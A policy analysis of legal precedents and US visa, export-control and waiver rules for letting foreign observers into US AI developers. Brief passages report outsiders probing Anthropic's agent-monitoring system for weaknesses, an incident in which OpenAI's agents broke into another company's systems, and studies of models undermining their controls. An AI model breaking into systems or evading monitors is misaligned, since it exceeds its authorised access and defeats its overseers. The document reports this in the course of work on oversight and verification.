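The United States accepts IAEA inspections by choice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only of states without nuclear weapons, but some of those states worried that inspections would raise their costs and expose trade secrets. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), President Johnson offered in 1967 to accept the same safeguards, except on weapons programs. The committee considered this offer critical to winning over countries such as Germany and Japan.

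After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program, partly next to sites the IAEA was inspecting. The agency then drew up a model Additional Protocol, which gives it more information and wider access. The United States signed its own version in 1998, with two additions that states without nuclear weapons do not get.

One addition, the national security exclusion, lets the United States refuse to apply the protocol wherever it decides that inspectors would gain access to "activities with direct national security significance", or to associated places or information. Under the committee's report, the United States has "sole discretion" over that decision. Officials can leave such a site out of the country's declarations and turn inspectors away if they ask to see it.

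The other addition concerns managed access, which means letting inspectors in under limits that protect unrelated secrets. Every country with an Additional Protocol may use managed access to protect trade secrets, safety or information that could help someone build a weapon. The United States may also use it to protect national security. In a side agreement, the United States and the IAEA listed measures that American officials may take:

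- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment
- log off computers and turn off data displays
- restrict instruments and environmental samples to the purpose of the visit
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of a site

Managed access suits buildings that house both civilian and secret work, because inspectors can check the civilian work while a secret machine in the next room stays covered.

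The protocol also gives the United States three months to reject an inspector whom the IAEA's board has approved, and lets it withdraw its acceptance later. If the United States does not object, it must issue a visa within a month of a request. The visa must allow repeated visits and last at least a year.

### What the 2006 act added

Congress's 2006 implementing act sets out how inspectors may enter private property. According to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the government must authorize each visit under the protocol and give the owner written notice of its purpose, the planned activities and the inspectors' names. The owner may refuse consent "for any reason or no reason", in which case officials can ask a judge for a warrant. If the IAEA is entitled to enter at two hours' notice or less, officials may go in without consent or a warrant, as far as the Constitution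 allows. Another section of the U.S. Code makes it illegal to willfully obstruct an authorized visit.

Under the act, an inspection also may not extend to research data, patent data, personnel data, pricing or most financial and sales data, unless the protocol requires it.

The security provisions in the U.S. Code are stricter than the protocol itself. They prohibit inspections under the protocol at any current or former Defense or Energy Department site of direct national security significance. They also bar inspectors who are nationals of state sponsors of terrorism and require US government staff to accompany inspectors at all times. At least every five years, the President must have officials assess whether the sites open to inspection still protect secret information.

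The NRC's rule can probably coexist with the act, even though nothing in the act may "be construed to permit" the disclosure of classified information to the IAEA. That wording most likely means that the act doesn't itself authorize such a disclosure but leaves other authority in place. The NRC's rule is older than the act and requires its own written authorization.

With so many exclusions, inspections in the United States can reveal little about its weapons, and the Senate committee noted that the IAEA fully understood this. The United States accepted inspections to share a burden it wanted other countries to carry. The U.S. Code records Congress's view that American participation is "completely voluntary" and may encourage other countries to accept inspections.

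### Soviet monitors at a missile plant in Utah

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), usually called the INF Treaty, gave each side the right to monitor the exits of one missile plant on the other's territory for 13 years. Soviet inspectors could monitor Hercules Plant Number 1 at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II missile, and American inspectors could live beside a Soviet plant at Votkinsk.

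A private company ran the plant at Magna, which was still making other rocket motors. No other American defense plant has ever had continuous Soviet inspection, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The first 22 monitors arrived in early July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported.

The treaty's inspection protocol, in a copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists, gave the monitors a legal status close to that of diplomats. Up to 30 could serve at the plant at a time, and all had to be Soviet citizens. The United States had 20 days to reject names on the Soviet government's list and 30 days to provide the others with visas valid for at least two years. American police could not search the monitors' homes, offices or papers, and prosecutors could not charge them with a crime unless the Soviet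 government waived their immunity. If a monitor broke the inspection rules or committed a crime, the United States could have him removed from the country immediately.

This immunity is a large concession. Prosecutors could try Linwei Ding for stealing Google's files, but the US could only have expelled a Soviet monitor who stole documents at Magna. The treaty therefore had to protect the plant mainly by limiting where the monitors could go and what they could examine.

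The monitors worked at the boundary of the production area. Before they arrived, the company and the US government put a nine-foot double fence around the 185-acre area and built one road that any vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile had to use to leave, according to a history of the inspections hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet side could place up to three buildings beside that road. The monitors could patrol the fence, weigh and measure departing vehicles, and look more closely at those large enough to hold a Pershing II first stage or a complete missile of the banned class.

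If such a vehicle carried a large closed container, the Americans had to show that no banned missile was inside. The monitors had no right to enter the workshops, read production records or ask how the company made its propellant.

American escorts had the right to accompany the monitors throughout their stay. The head of the American inspection agency said the escorts' job was "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more." Monitors could travel up to 50 kilometers from the plant, but only for leisure and with the escorts' permission.

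The protocol let the monitors report home and telephone their embassy. Moscow alone decided whether they could disclose what they learned to anyone else. Negotiators could give the Soviet Union more freedom than allies have with American secrets because the monitors learned mainly the sizes and weights of vehicles and their loads.

A country could withdraw from the treaty only if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, and it had to give six months' notice. The monitoring rights expired in 2001, after 13 years, but the treaty lasted until August 2, 2019, six months after the United States gave notice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

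### Foreign liaison officers

The closest existing equivalent of a resident observer is the foreign liaison officer, who represents her own government inside an American defense organization. The Department of Defense's *Visits and Assignments of Foreign Nationals* (2005) defines her as an official of a foreign defense establishment who is authorized by her government or an international organization to act for it, and who is certified by the Pentagon. The Defense Technology Security Administration, which is responsible for the policy, says on its *Foreign National Visits and Assignments Program* page that the Pentagon and its cleared contractors receive thousands of official foreign visitors a year, including hundreds of foreign government representatives on assignment.

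A British officer's assignment to a Pentagon research office normally requires a legally binding agreement between the British and US governments. Officers who support an American arms sale can instead be covered by the sale documents if their government already has a general security agreement with the United States. For classified work, the British government must also vouch for the officer.

A disclosure letter then sets out what kinds of information officials may show her, the highest classification allowed, and the purpose of the disclosure. An American contact officer oversees her meetings and requests. She may not receive information classified above the limit that the National Disclosure Policy sets for her country, and the 2005 directive forbids officials from raising that limit just to accommodate a liaison officer.

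Under the directive, approval of an official visit can also serve as an exemption from the licensing requirements of the EAR or the ITAR, but only for a government program. Contractors may not use it to avoid the ITAR's licensing requirements for a commercial program. If the British officer moved to a contractor's factory, the Pentagon would first have to agree in writing with the factory and its security agency on who would oversee her. The approval would cover only the technology in her government program.

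Even in an approved post, a foreign liaison officer may take custody of classified papers only if her terms of certification allow it and she has courier documents, according to a Pentagon security handbook hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

These controls depend on the people who apply them. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2016) examined foreign officers at US Special Operations Command and found problems with their access to secure areas and computer systems, as well as possible improper disclosure of classified information. The officers had their governments' sponsorship, but they worked among Americans every day, and written limits on disclosure are hard to maintain when colleagues ask each other questions. The inspector general recommended updating the 2005 directive, including its criteria for making exceptions.

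### F-35 partner staff and the removal of Turkey

The United States developed the F-35 fighter with eight partner countries, whose staff could work in the joint program office because the governments had agreed to it in a memorandum. A Lockheed Martin manager told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the 2002 agreements set out the partners' benefits, including participation in the office (openparliament.ca). A later memorandum on production and support took effect on December 31, 2006, according to a Department of Defense agreement on testing the aircraft. The F-35 Joint Program Office describes itself as the US government's representative and the agency that implements that memorandum.

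Partner staff do some of the program's work. A copy of a testing agreement posted on berthub.eu describes them as military or civilian employees of a partner government who perform engineering, technical, financial, planning or other functions "in furtherance of the Project". A British engineer on the test team, for example, has to understand parts of the aircraft to help evaluate it. Someone who only counted finished aircraft at the factory gate would not need that knowledge.

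Even so, working in the program office did not give partners' staff access to everything the office knew, and partners could not be sure of getting the most sensitive technology. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) reported that partner countries, especially the United Kingdom, feared the United States would withhold the stealth and avionics technology they needed to maintain and modify their own aircraft. The governments planned further agreements to address this, with a separate annex for each country.

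Turkey's removal from the F-35 program in 2019 showed how quickly access could end. Turkey was buying the S-400, a Russian air-defense system that American officials feared would help reveal the F-35's weaknesses. In early June, the acting defense secretary warned Turkey that training of its personnel in the United States would end by July 31 unless it gave up the purchase. On June 7, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon official in charge of buying weapons, told a briefing that the steps were reversible.

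Turkey went ahead with the purchase, and on July 17 the United States announced that it was suspending Turkey from the program and starting to remove it. Marine Corps Times' *Turkey officially kicked out of F-35 program* (2019) reported that all Turkish F-35 personnel, including 20 in the joint program office, had to leave the country by July 31. According to Inside Defense, the Pentagon planned to cancel the travel orders and access cards that let the Turkish staff into the office.

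Lord said that the United States and the other partners "were aligned" on the decision to remove Turkey, VOA reported. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press Release Regarding the U.S.’s removing of Turkey from F35 Program* (2019) called the removal a unilateral step without "any legitimate justification" and complained that Washington had ignored an offer to form a working group on the S-400. The United States removed Turkey because of its choice of weapons and did not accuse the 20 people in the program office of doing anything wrong.

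Turkey also had more bargaining power than most countries with staff at US sites, but Washington still removed the Turkish staff. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the aircraft, and the United States expected to spend $500 million to $600 million on moving that work elsewhere. Removing a foreign observer who makes nothing the host needs would cost far less.

### How the precedents compare

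| People admitted | Nationality | Legal basis | Depth of access | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons inspectors | International teams | Chemical Weapons Convention; License Exception GOV removes the need for an export license | Can see equipment and discuss controlled technology related to the inspection site | BIS could withdraw the exception, but the treaty would still bind the United States |
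| IAEA inspectors | International; the 2006 act bars nationals of state sponsors of terrorism | Safeguards agreement, Additional Protocol and 2006 act; NRC rule for classified matter | Mainly declared civilian activities; some classified matter with written authorization, but no Restricted Data | The United States can reject an inspector, refuse an authorization or use the national security exclusion |
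| Soviet monitors at Magna | Soviet | INF Treaty | The fence, the exits and large departing loads | Either country with six months' notice; the United States could expel a monitor who broke the rules |
| Foreign liaison officers | Countries with an agreement with the United States | Binding agreement or arms-sale documents, plus a disclosure letter | Information approved for their government, sometimes classified | The agreement sets the terms of the post, and US officials control each disclosure |
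| F-35 partner staff | Partner countries | Memorandum among the partner governments | Day-to-day program work, using technology the United States agrees to release | In practice the United States, as Turkey found |

The people with the deepest access came from friendly countries, and the United States controlled what they saw. The Soviet monitors had firmer legal rights and more freedom to report, but they worked only at the site perimeter. None of these arrangements gave a rival state's officials both a close view of secret technology and secure legal rights.

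### Where the analogy to AI fails

Most of the inspectors were looking for something they could already describe. At Magna, the monitors knew the length and diameter of a Pershing II stage, so they could answer most of their questions with a tape measure and a scale. An IAEA inspector can often compare the amount of nuclear material at a plant with the amount in its records. Neither kind of inspector needs to learn how to build a better missile or reactor.

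Some questions about AI are similar. If two countries agreed to limit the number of advanced chips in a data center, an observer could count the racks and compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw, without seeing any code. The company could also cover the equipment's interior. The Magna arrangement would be a fairly good model for this.

It would be a poor template for finding out what a developer can do with those chips. Computing power is only a rough guide to a model's quality, so an observer who just counts hardware could miss a large advance in training methods. To notice it, she might have to read training code, compare experiments and question researchers, and she would then be learning the know-how the company most wants to protect.

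Managed access also works less well at AI developers. An inspector at a missile plant may need only an object's size and weight, which can be checked while it is covered, but a computer with its screen off reveals almost nothing about the model it is running. A company that withholds its code, test records and training logs is withholding most of what the observer came to examine. The 2006 act has the same weakness as a precedent for AI, because it generally keeps inspectors away from research data, and research is much of what a frontier developer does.

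An observer at the gate would also miss model weights, the most important thing that could leave. A Pershing II stage needed a large truck, but someone can send weights over a network or carry them out on a drive. Monitoring a data center's exits would mean monitoring its network traffic, which includes customers' private data and the company's other secrets.

Negotiators could narrow the gap by turning some questions about technology into measurements. The company could run an agreed test in front of the observer and show her only the score, much as the monitors at Magna read a weight off a scale. But she would have to know that the company was testing its best model and had not prepared it for the questions. To check this, she would need some understanding of how the company trains and stores its models.

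OPCW inspectors have the access closest to what a foreign observer at an AI developer would need, since they can look at controlled technology, ask about it and use the knowledge elsewhere. But their task is narrower: they check whether a plant is making or diverting particular chemicals. An AI observer who asked why a new model had improved so much could learn how to reproduce the improvement, and her government could use that knowledge even if she never copied a file.

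## What would a foreign observer at a US AI developer need today?

A foreign observer, even a Chinese government official, who only reads reports and interviews staff at a US AI developer needs a visa and the company's consent, but no export license. Export law would usually let the company show such an official its model weights too. Classified work is closed to nearly every observer. In practice, observers may not get all the access the law allows. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British government testers until US officials had checked the models, though it imposed no license requirement.

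Suppose three people each want to spend six months at the California developer. The first is a British citizen who works for the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The second is an Indian citizen employed by an international inspectorate in Vienna. The third is a Chinese citizen who works for a civilian ministry in Beijing. None of them has a green card, none of their employers is on the Entity List, and no treaty on AI observers exists. US law gives them no right to enter an AI developer's premises, so the company can refuse all three or set its own limits on what they see.

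### Visas and foreign-agent laws

The British evaluator and the Chinese official would normally need A-2 visas, which are for foreign government employees on official business. Officials can't use ordinary visitor visas for this. But the State Department might not accept six months at a private company as official business, because the A-2 category is much better suited to embassy duties and talks between governments.

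The Indian inspector could get the equivalent visa for international staff, the G-4, only if the President has designated her inspectorate under the International Organizations Immunities Act. This 1945 law gives legal privileges to certain bodies that the United States takes part in. Otherwise she might have to apply for a B-1 business visa, which suits a week of meetings better than a long posting. Immigration law also lets consular officers refuse anyone they reasonably believe is coming to evade export controls. They are most likely to suspect the Chinese official of this.

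Under 18 U.S.C. 951, anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control must first notify the Attorney General. Failing to do so carries up to ten years in prison. An observer who reports to their government fits that description, but the law exempts accredited diplomats and officials whom their government publicly acknowledges and sponsors. One way to qualify as a sponsored official is to file a notification of status with the State Department. An observer should do this before arriving, because a press release from the company might not be enough to qualify.

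Section 951 probably doesn't apply to the Indian inspector, who works for an international inspectorate, unless the Indian government is also directing her. If the President has designated the inspectorate, the 1945 act gives her the same exemptions from foreign-agent registration as a foreign official.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) is narrower. It requires people to register if they do certain kinds of work for a foreign principal, such as trying to influence US policy or public opinion. Watching a company and reporting home is not one of them. The British evaluator might have to register if she started briefing members of Congress on what an AI law should say. FARA exempts foreign officials whose duties are on record at the State Department, but only for work within those duties.

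### Reports and interviews

All three observers could see budgets, training schedules, safety policies, incident reports and test scores without an export license. They could also talk to staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes that inspectors interview key employees about security concerns and check whether a company has kept the commitments in its safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

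Observers can learn a lot this way. Suppose the company has promised to train no model with more than 10^27 operations, and its records show 50,000 chips on site, each capable of at most 10^15 operations a second. During an observer's six-month stay, those chips could perform at most about 7.9 × 10^26 operations, which is too few to break the promise. She could check the records against the electricity bill without seeing any code. Her calculation would not cover chips elsewhere, though. *Verification methods* lists one obvious way around such checks, which is to finish the work at an organization that has not registered as an AI developer.

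The main legal risk is that staff will disclose controlled technology in conversation. For example, an engineer explaining why a project is late might describe a confidential chip design. The company could reduce this risk by briefing staff beforehand and sending a compliance officer to each interview, but an employee worried about safety may say less with the officer present.

Giving an observer access to documents can also involve giving her access to a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned in June that foreign staff can reach a restricted model through internal tools that send it requests. If Commerce issued another letter like the one to Anthropic, an observer might violate it just by searching the company's reports with an AI assistant. The company could avoid this by giving her the reports as ordinary files.

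### An unreleased model

If BIS's advisory opinions on cloud software apply, none of the three needs a license just to use an unreleased model, though Commerce took the opposite view in June.

If particular answers from a model can be controlled technology, as Khawam and Schnabel argue, the observer's nationality matters again. A license exception might cover some of the answers a British evaluator gets when testing a model on weapons questions. Sharing military technical data with a foreigner normally requires permission from the State Department, though an ITAR exemption adopted in 2024 covers some defense trade with the United Kingdom among approved users. The Indian inspector would need a license for such data, and the State Department would also have reason to worry that a report she sent to Vienna could reach Chinese colleagues at her inspectorate. The department's policy is to refuse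 a license for the Chinese official.

The company could leave the model's safeguards on and forbid weapons questions, but then the observer could not learn the model's most dangerous capabilities. Or American staff could run the dangerous tests and show her only the scores.

The law on model use could also change quickly. Mayer Brown points out that BIS could put models above some technical threshold into its temporary class for unlisted items, ECCN 0Y521. Such a control would apply to every developer.

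### Weights and training code

If the company shows an observer unpublished weights or training code, it makes a deemed export to the observer's country, such as the United Kingdom, India or China. It usually needs no license because ordinary weights and training code are not on the export control list. Under the rules as written, the company could show a Chinese official the weights of its best model immediately, but it may have to wait two months for permission to show its own Indian engineer a chip design.

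A careful company would not rely on this, because the military-intelligence rule that Lutnick cited in June also applies to unlisted items. The official works for a civilian ministry, but the company can't know who the ministry will share information with. Commerce could also send the company a letter requiring a license.

Taking technical information out of the United States is a separate export from seeing it there. When the Indian inspector reads code in California, the company is deemed to export it to India. If she then puts its technical details in a report to Vienna, that is an export to Austria, and sending the report on to the inspectorate's member states could create many more. This matters little for unlisted code, but for a controlled chip design, someone would have to check each destination.

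The biggest obstacle to this level of access is getting the company's consent. The company might let an observer read selected code on one of its own computers, but it has strong commercial reasons not to let anyone leave with a copy of the weights.

### Classified deployments

If an intelligence agency uses the developer's model, the company can't decide alone to let an observer watch. The British evaluator has the best chance. She would need the British government's backing, a US decision to release the information to the United Kingdom, and either a contract or an intergovernmental agreement that covers the visit. A 1958 defense agreement lets the two countries share some nuclear weapons information, but it was not written for AI observers.

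India's security arrangements with the United States would not cover the Indian inspector, because she represents the inspectorate, which would need its own agreement. The Chinese official has no realistic way to get access, since US officials would have to agree to release the secrets to China.

The table below assumes that the company consents and that Commerce has not sent it a letter. The third column gives rules that are clear from the legal texts, and the fourth gives the most likely way to apply them to an observer.

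| Access | Observer | Settled law | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any level | British evaluator | Needs a visa; section 951 exempts a publicly acknowledged official | An A-2 visa may be possible; FARA does not apply if she only reports home |
| Any level | Indian inspector | Needs a visa; a G-4 requires a designated organization | Section 951 does not apply unless a government directs her; FARA does not apply if she only reports to her organization |
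| Any level | Chinese official | Needs a visa; section 951 exempts a publicly acknowledged official | An A-2 visa is less likely; FARA does not apply if he only reports home |
| Reports and interviews | All three | No export license, ITAR permission or clearance for business information or published material | The company can keep interviews away from controlled technology |
| Unreleased model | British evaluator | Controlled technology needs a license or exception; military data needs ITAR permission or an exemption | Using the model needs no license, but some answers may |
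| Unreleased model | Indian inspector | Controlled technology needs a license or exception; military data needs an ITAR license | Same as for the British evaluator, with more doubt about who will read her reports |
| Unreleased model | Chinese official | Controlled technology normally needs a license; ITAR policy is to deny | Using the model needs no license, but weapons tests are too risky to allow |
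| Weights and training code | British evaluator | Unlisted files normally need no license; controlled chip files may | A license exception may cover some chip files |
| Weights and training code | Indian inspector | Same rules, applied to India | Technical reports to Vienna need a separate check |
| Weights and training code | Chinese official | Unlisted files normally need no license; military-intelligence recipients do | A careful company would apply for a license or refuse |
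| Classified deployments | British evaluator | Needs a disclosure decision, a British security assurance and a contract or agreement that covers the visit | Possible if both governments want it |
| Classified deployments | Indian inspector | Needs a disclosure decision and an agreement that covers her organization | Closed until the inspectorate has such an agreement |
| Classified deployments | Chinese official | Needs a decision to release the information to China | Closed in practice |

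### How British testers lost and regained access

The UK institute's experience is a good test of the table's account of unreleased models. Leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release since the British government set it up in 2023. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the UK institute and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

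The institute's staff must have lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else on June 12, 2026. They probably regained it only when the restrictions ended. Mayer Brown reports that the partial reopening on June 26 was for what Anthropic called "U.S. organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure", which does not include a British agency.

In September the institute was denied access again, this time without a license requirement. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic launched the model on September 1 without first giving it to the institute for testing, although similar American organizations did receive it beforehand. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also reports that Anthropic declined to submit the model. Anthropic did not explain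 why at the time.

A likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and explained the order of testing by saying, "Because they're American companies". Anthropic apparently agreed, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

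The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its public release, around the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. American officials may have finished with GPT-6 Astra by then, or the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

The UK government announced on October 12 that the institute would keep its early access after all. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

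The institute is probably the foreign evaluator that the US government trusts most, and it still lost access twice in four months. The second time, British officials had to negotiate because there was no license to apply for and no decision to appeal. A Chinese official would have a far weaker negotiating position.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers have recently let outsiders work inside their offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first case, from March 2026. An employee of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of its system for monitoring AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's agents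 had broken into another company's systems. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The last category suggests that the researchers may see some of what Anthropic most wants to keep secret.

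OpenAI's program is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on November 16, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that starts in early December. Transluce's staff may use at least one internal model and read models' raw reasoning, but may publish results only about released models. Transluce says this is not employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the program falls far short of what OpenAI promised.

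Neither the terms that Transluce published nor the METR terms in the Ukrainian report exclude foreign nationals. But OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, so it could still reject someone because of foreign ties. Export rules treat a foreign evaluator on a work visa much like a foreign employee. The company can show her most things but must check for controlled technology first.

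These programs show that a developer can give outsiders close access and keep operating, but a foreign government's observer would be harder to accept. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies protect trade secrets with cooling-off periods, which delay an evaluator's move to a competitor. That could work for someone from a nonprofit, but it can't work for an official whose job is to return to her ministry and brief it on what she learned.

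Charnock and colleagues also expect that embedded evaluators could one day check whether companies are keeping promises to slow development. Other governments would want to know this about American developers, and might be able to learn it from an American evaluator.

### American intermediaries and filtered readings

A US citizen can read weights and training code without a deemed export. He could then tell a foreign observer only his conclusion, for example that no training run had exceeded an agreed limit. The company would not need a license to share that conclusion, because it would not help anyone build a model. With a clearance and a need to know, he could also examine a classified deployment, but officials would have to approve what he told the observer about it.

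Under Section 951, an American who agrees to inspect a company under the British government's direction may have to notify the Attorney General, whereas a publicly acknowledged British official would not. The law exempts people engaged in legal commercial transactions, which might cover an ordinary auditing contract. It would be safer for the American to work for an independent organization and take no orders from the British government, but that government would then have less reason to regard him as its own witness.

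Instruments can do some of the intermediary's work. A meter can record a data center's electricity use, and a program can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a file. If the hash of the model in use matches that of the model the company tested, the observer knows the two are the same without seeing either. *Verification methods* describes inspections based on this principle, in which inspectors learn enough to rule out an unauthorized training run without learning what the computers are working on.

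An observer who depends on American intermediaries can't vouch for what they saw. She can report only that an American told her the limit had held, and her government presumably sent her because it didn't trust Americans to say so. Filtered readings have a similar weakness, because the company could connect the meter to the wrong building or compute the hash of the wrong file.

An intermediary may have to leave out much of what it learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still state its main conclusions and say whether they depended on the missing evidence, which is more than a foreign visitor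 could expect at a cleared site. But a reader in Beijing has to trust METR's judgment, and METR admits that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations.

The observer can depend less on the intermediary by choosing which training runs the intermediary checks. If the company provides a numbered list of its runs and 5% of them broke the rules, a random sample of 20 has about a 64% chance of including at least one violation, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. The observer could also have a second American check the same runs separately and compare the answers. These steps make it harder for the company to prepare a few clean examples, but they do not help if the list is incomplete or both Americans are lying. The Chinese official could truthfully tell Beijing that he had chosen the 60 runs himself, but he would have to take the Americans' word for what was in them.

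## What waivers could permit foreign observers, and how firm would they be?

In general, the easier a waiver is to grant, the less a rival state can rely on it. The Commerce Department could let a foreign observer see export-controlled work at an AI developer with one letter and withdraw permission with another. A treaty backed by an act of Congress would be much harder to undo, but the treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the act would need a majority in both houses. Several other waivers fall between these two.

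An observer needs no waiver today to see unlisted material, which includes most model weights and training code. A waiver would still be useful in case a new control were suddenly imposed, like the one on Anthropic's models. It could be essential for access to controlled chip designs, military data and classified work.

| Waiver | Who grants it | What it could cover | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
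| Letter or individual license | Commerce Department | Named people or bodies, for a named model or technology | Another letter, without notice |
| General license | BIS, by rule | A class of people and a class of technology | A new rule; BIS can also single out one person |
| License exception | BIS, by rule | Listed bodies, for the items the exception names | A new rule, or suspension without notice |
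| ITAR exception | State Department | Military technical data | A new decision by the department |
| Presidential decision | The President | Classified information, except where a statute forbids it | A new decision by this president or the next |
| Treaty and implementing act | The President and Congress | Whatever the two texts cover, including a right of entry | Withdrawal from the treaty, or a later statute |

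### A letter or license for one observer

The Commerce Department's letter of June 26, 2026, which partly lifted the controls on Mythos 5, shows how simple a waiver can be. Semafor quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use the model. He named the partners in an annex and included their foreign employees. If he had added the UK's AI Security Institute to the annex, a French citizen on its staff could have used Mythos 5, just as a British colleague could.

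Such a letter is enough when Commerce imposed the license requirement by letter. If the observer wants to see technology on the Commerce Control List, the company needs an individual license or an exception. The Bureau of Industry and Security can revise, suspend or revoke any license "without notice", according to its *Revocation or suspension of licenses*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke a license even if the holder has done nothing wrong. BIS amended its rules in 2011 to make this clear, explaining in the *Export Administration Regulations* that the United States might later acquire an interest, including a foreign policy interest, in a licensed transaction. A dispute over Taiwan could therefore end a Chinese official's access to a chip project even if he had met every condition of his license.

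Lutnick made the same point about his own letter, reserving the right to "reevaluate and adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed, Axios reported.

### A general license for a class of people

In September 2024, BIS put new controls on technology for quantum computers and for gate-all-around transistors, a design used in the most advanced chips. BIS would normally refuse to license this technology for a group of countries that includes China and Russia, so the controls could have shut many foreign employees out of their own projects.

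To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general license, which is a standing permission for everyone who fits its terms. Its *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) sets different terms for chip and quantum technology. The chip permission covers nationals of the restricted countries who were already employees or contractors on September 6, 2024, and extends to later versions of the same technology. The quantum permission has no cutoff date, so a Chinese physicist who joined a company in 2026 can use it too.

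BIS gave practical reasons for this. More than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and BIS thought requiring licenses for staff from the restricted countries would be "devastating to the continued progress" of the field. It also noted that chip companies already have strong commercial reasons to vet employees and limit access to their designs.

In return, companies must report to BIS every year on their use of the general license. For quantum staff, the report includes the same personal details as a license application. When one of these employees leaves, the company must tell BIS within 30 days and say, if it knows, whether the person is going to a restricted country. BIS can also require a license for a single quantum researcher whose access concerns it, without affecting anyone else's access.

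The general license was still in force in late November 2026 and has no expiry date, according to the text kept by BIS. BIS could have set one, as it did for a separate general license for dealings with certain foreign affiliates of listed organizations, which had an end date of December 1, 2025. BIS could still withdraw the quantum permission, and when it created the permission, it asked the public what would happen if it did so.

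A Chinese official stationed at a quantum computing company might argue that the permission already covers him, because it applies to "foreign persons" from the restricted countries. BIS would probably disagree, since its reporting rules refer to employees and its reasons for the permission all concern skilled staff. To write a general license for AI observers, BIS would need a different justification, such as the benefit to the United States of reassuring a rival.

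### A new license exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has an exception that lets chemical weapons inspectors receive controlled technology, and it could add a similar one for AI observers. A rule for the United Arab Emirates shows how BIS can limit an exception to organizations it has chosen.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) made more of an existing exception, the Strategic Trade Authorization, available to bodies that BIS lists in a supplement to the EAR. The list includes the UAE's government agencies, but not state-owned companies or the agencies' contractors. The permission also covers deemed exports to UAE nationals. Other companies can ask to join the list, and BIS considers their record and their ability to comply.

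BIS can attach a condition to one name on a list without changing the others. Two Emirati AI companies may receive advanced chips without a license, but must reapply to keep that status if they have not become US companies by April 6, 2027. In an exception for observers, BIS could list the British institute with no time limit and a Chinese ministry for one year.

The UAE rule took effect on July 10, 2026, the day BIS released it, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts such rules from the usual requirement to ask for public comments first. The political process was slower, and the rule came 14 months after the US and UAE governments made a technology agreement. BIS expected the change to save only about 50 license applications a year, so it is willing to write an exception that few exporters will use, and an exception for observers at AI developers would also cover few people.

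An observer exception would still have several gaps unless BIS drafted it carefully. The July 2026 version of eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* allows only a few exceptions for advanced chip technology going to China, so BIS would have to add the new one to that group. If BIS put frontier models in its temporary class for unlisted items, it would have to include the observer exception in that entry too. Commerce also can't use an exception to release anything that another department alone controls.

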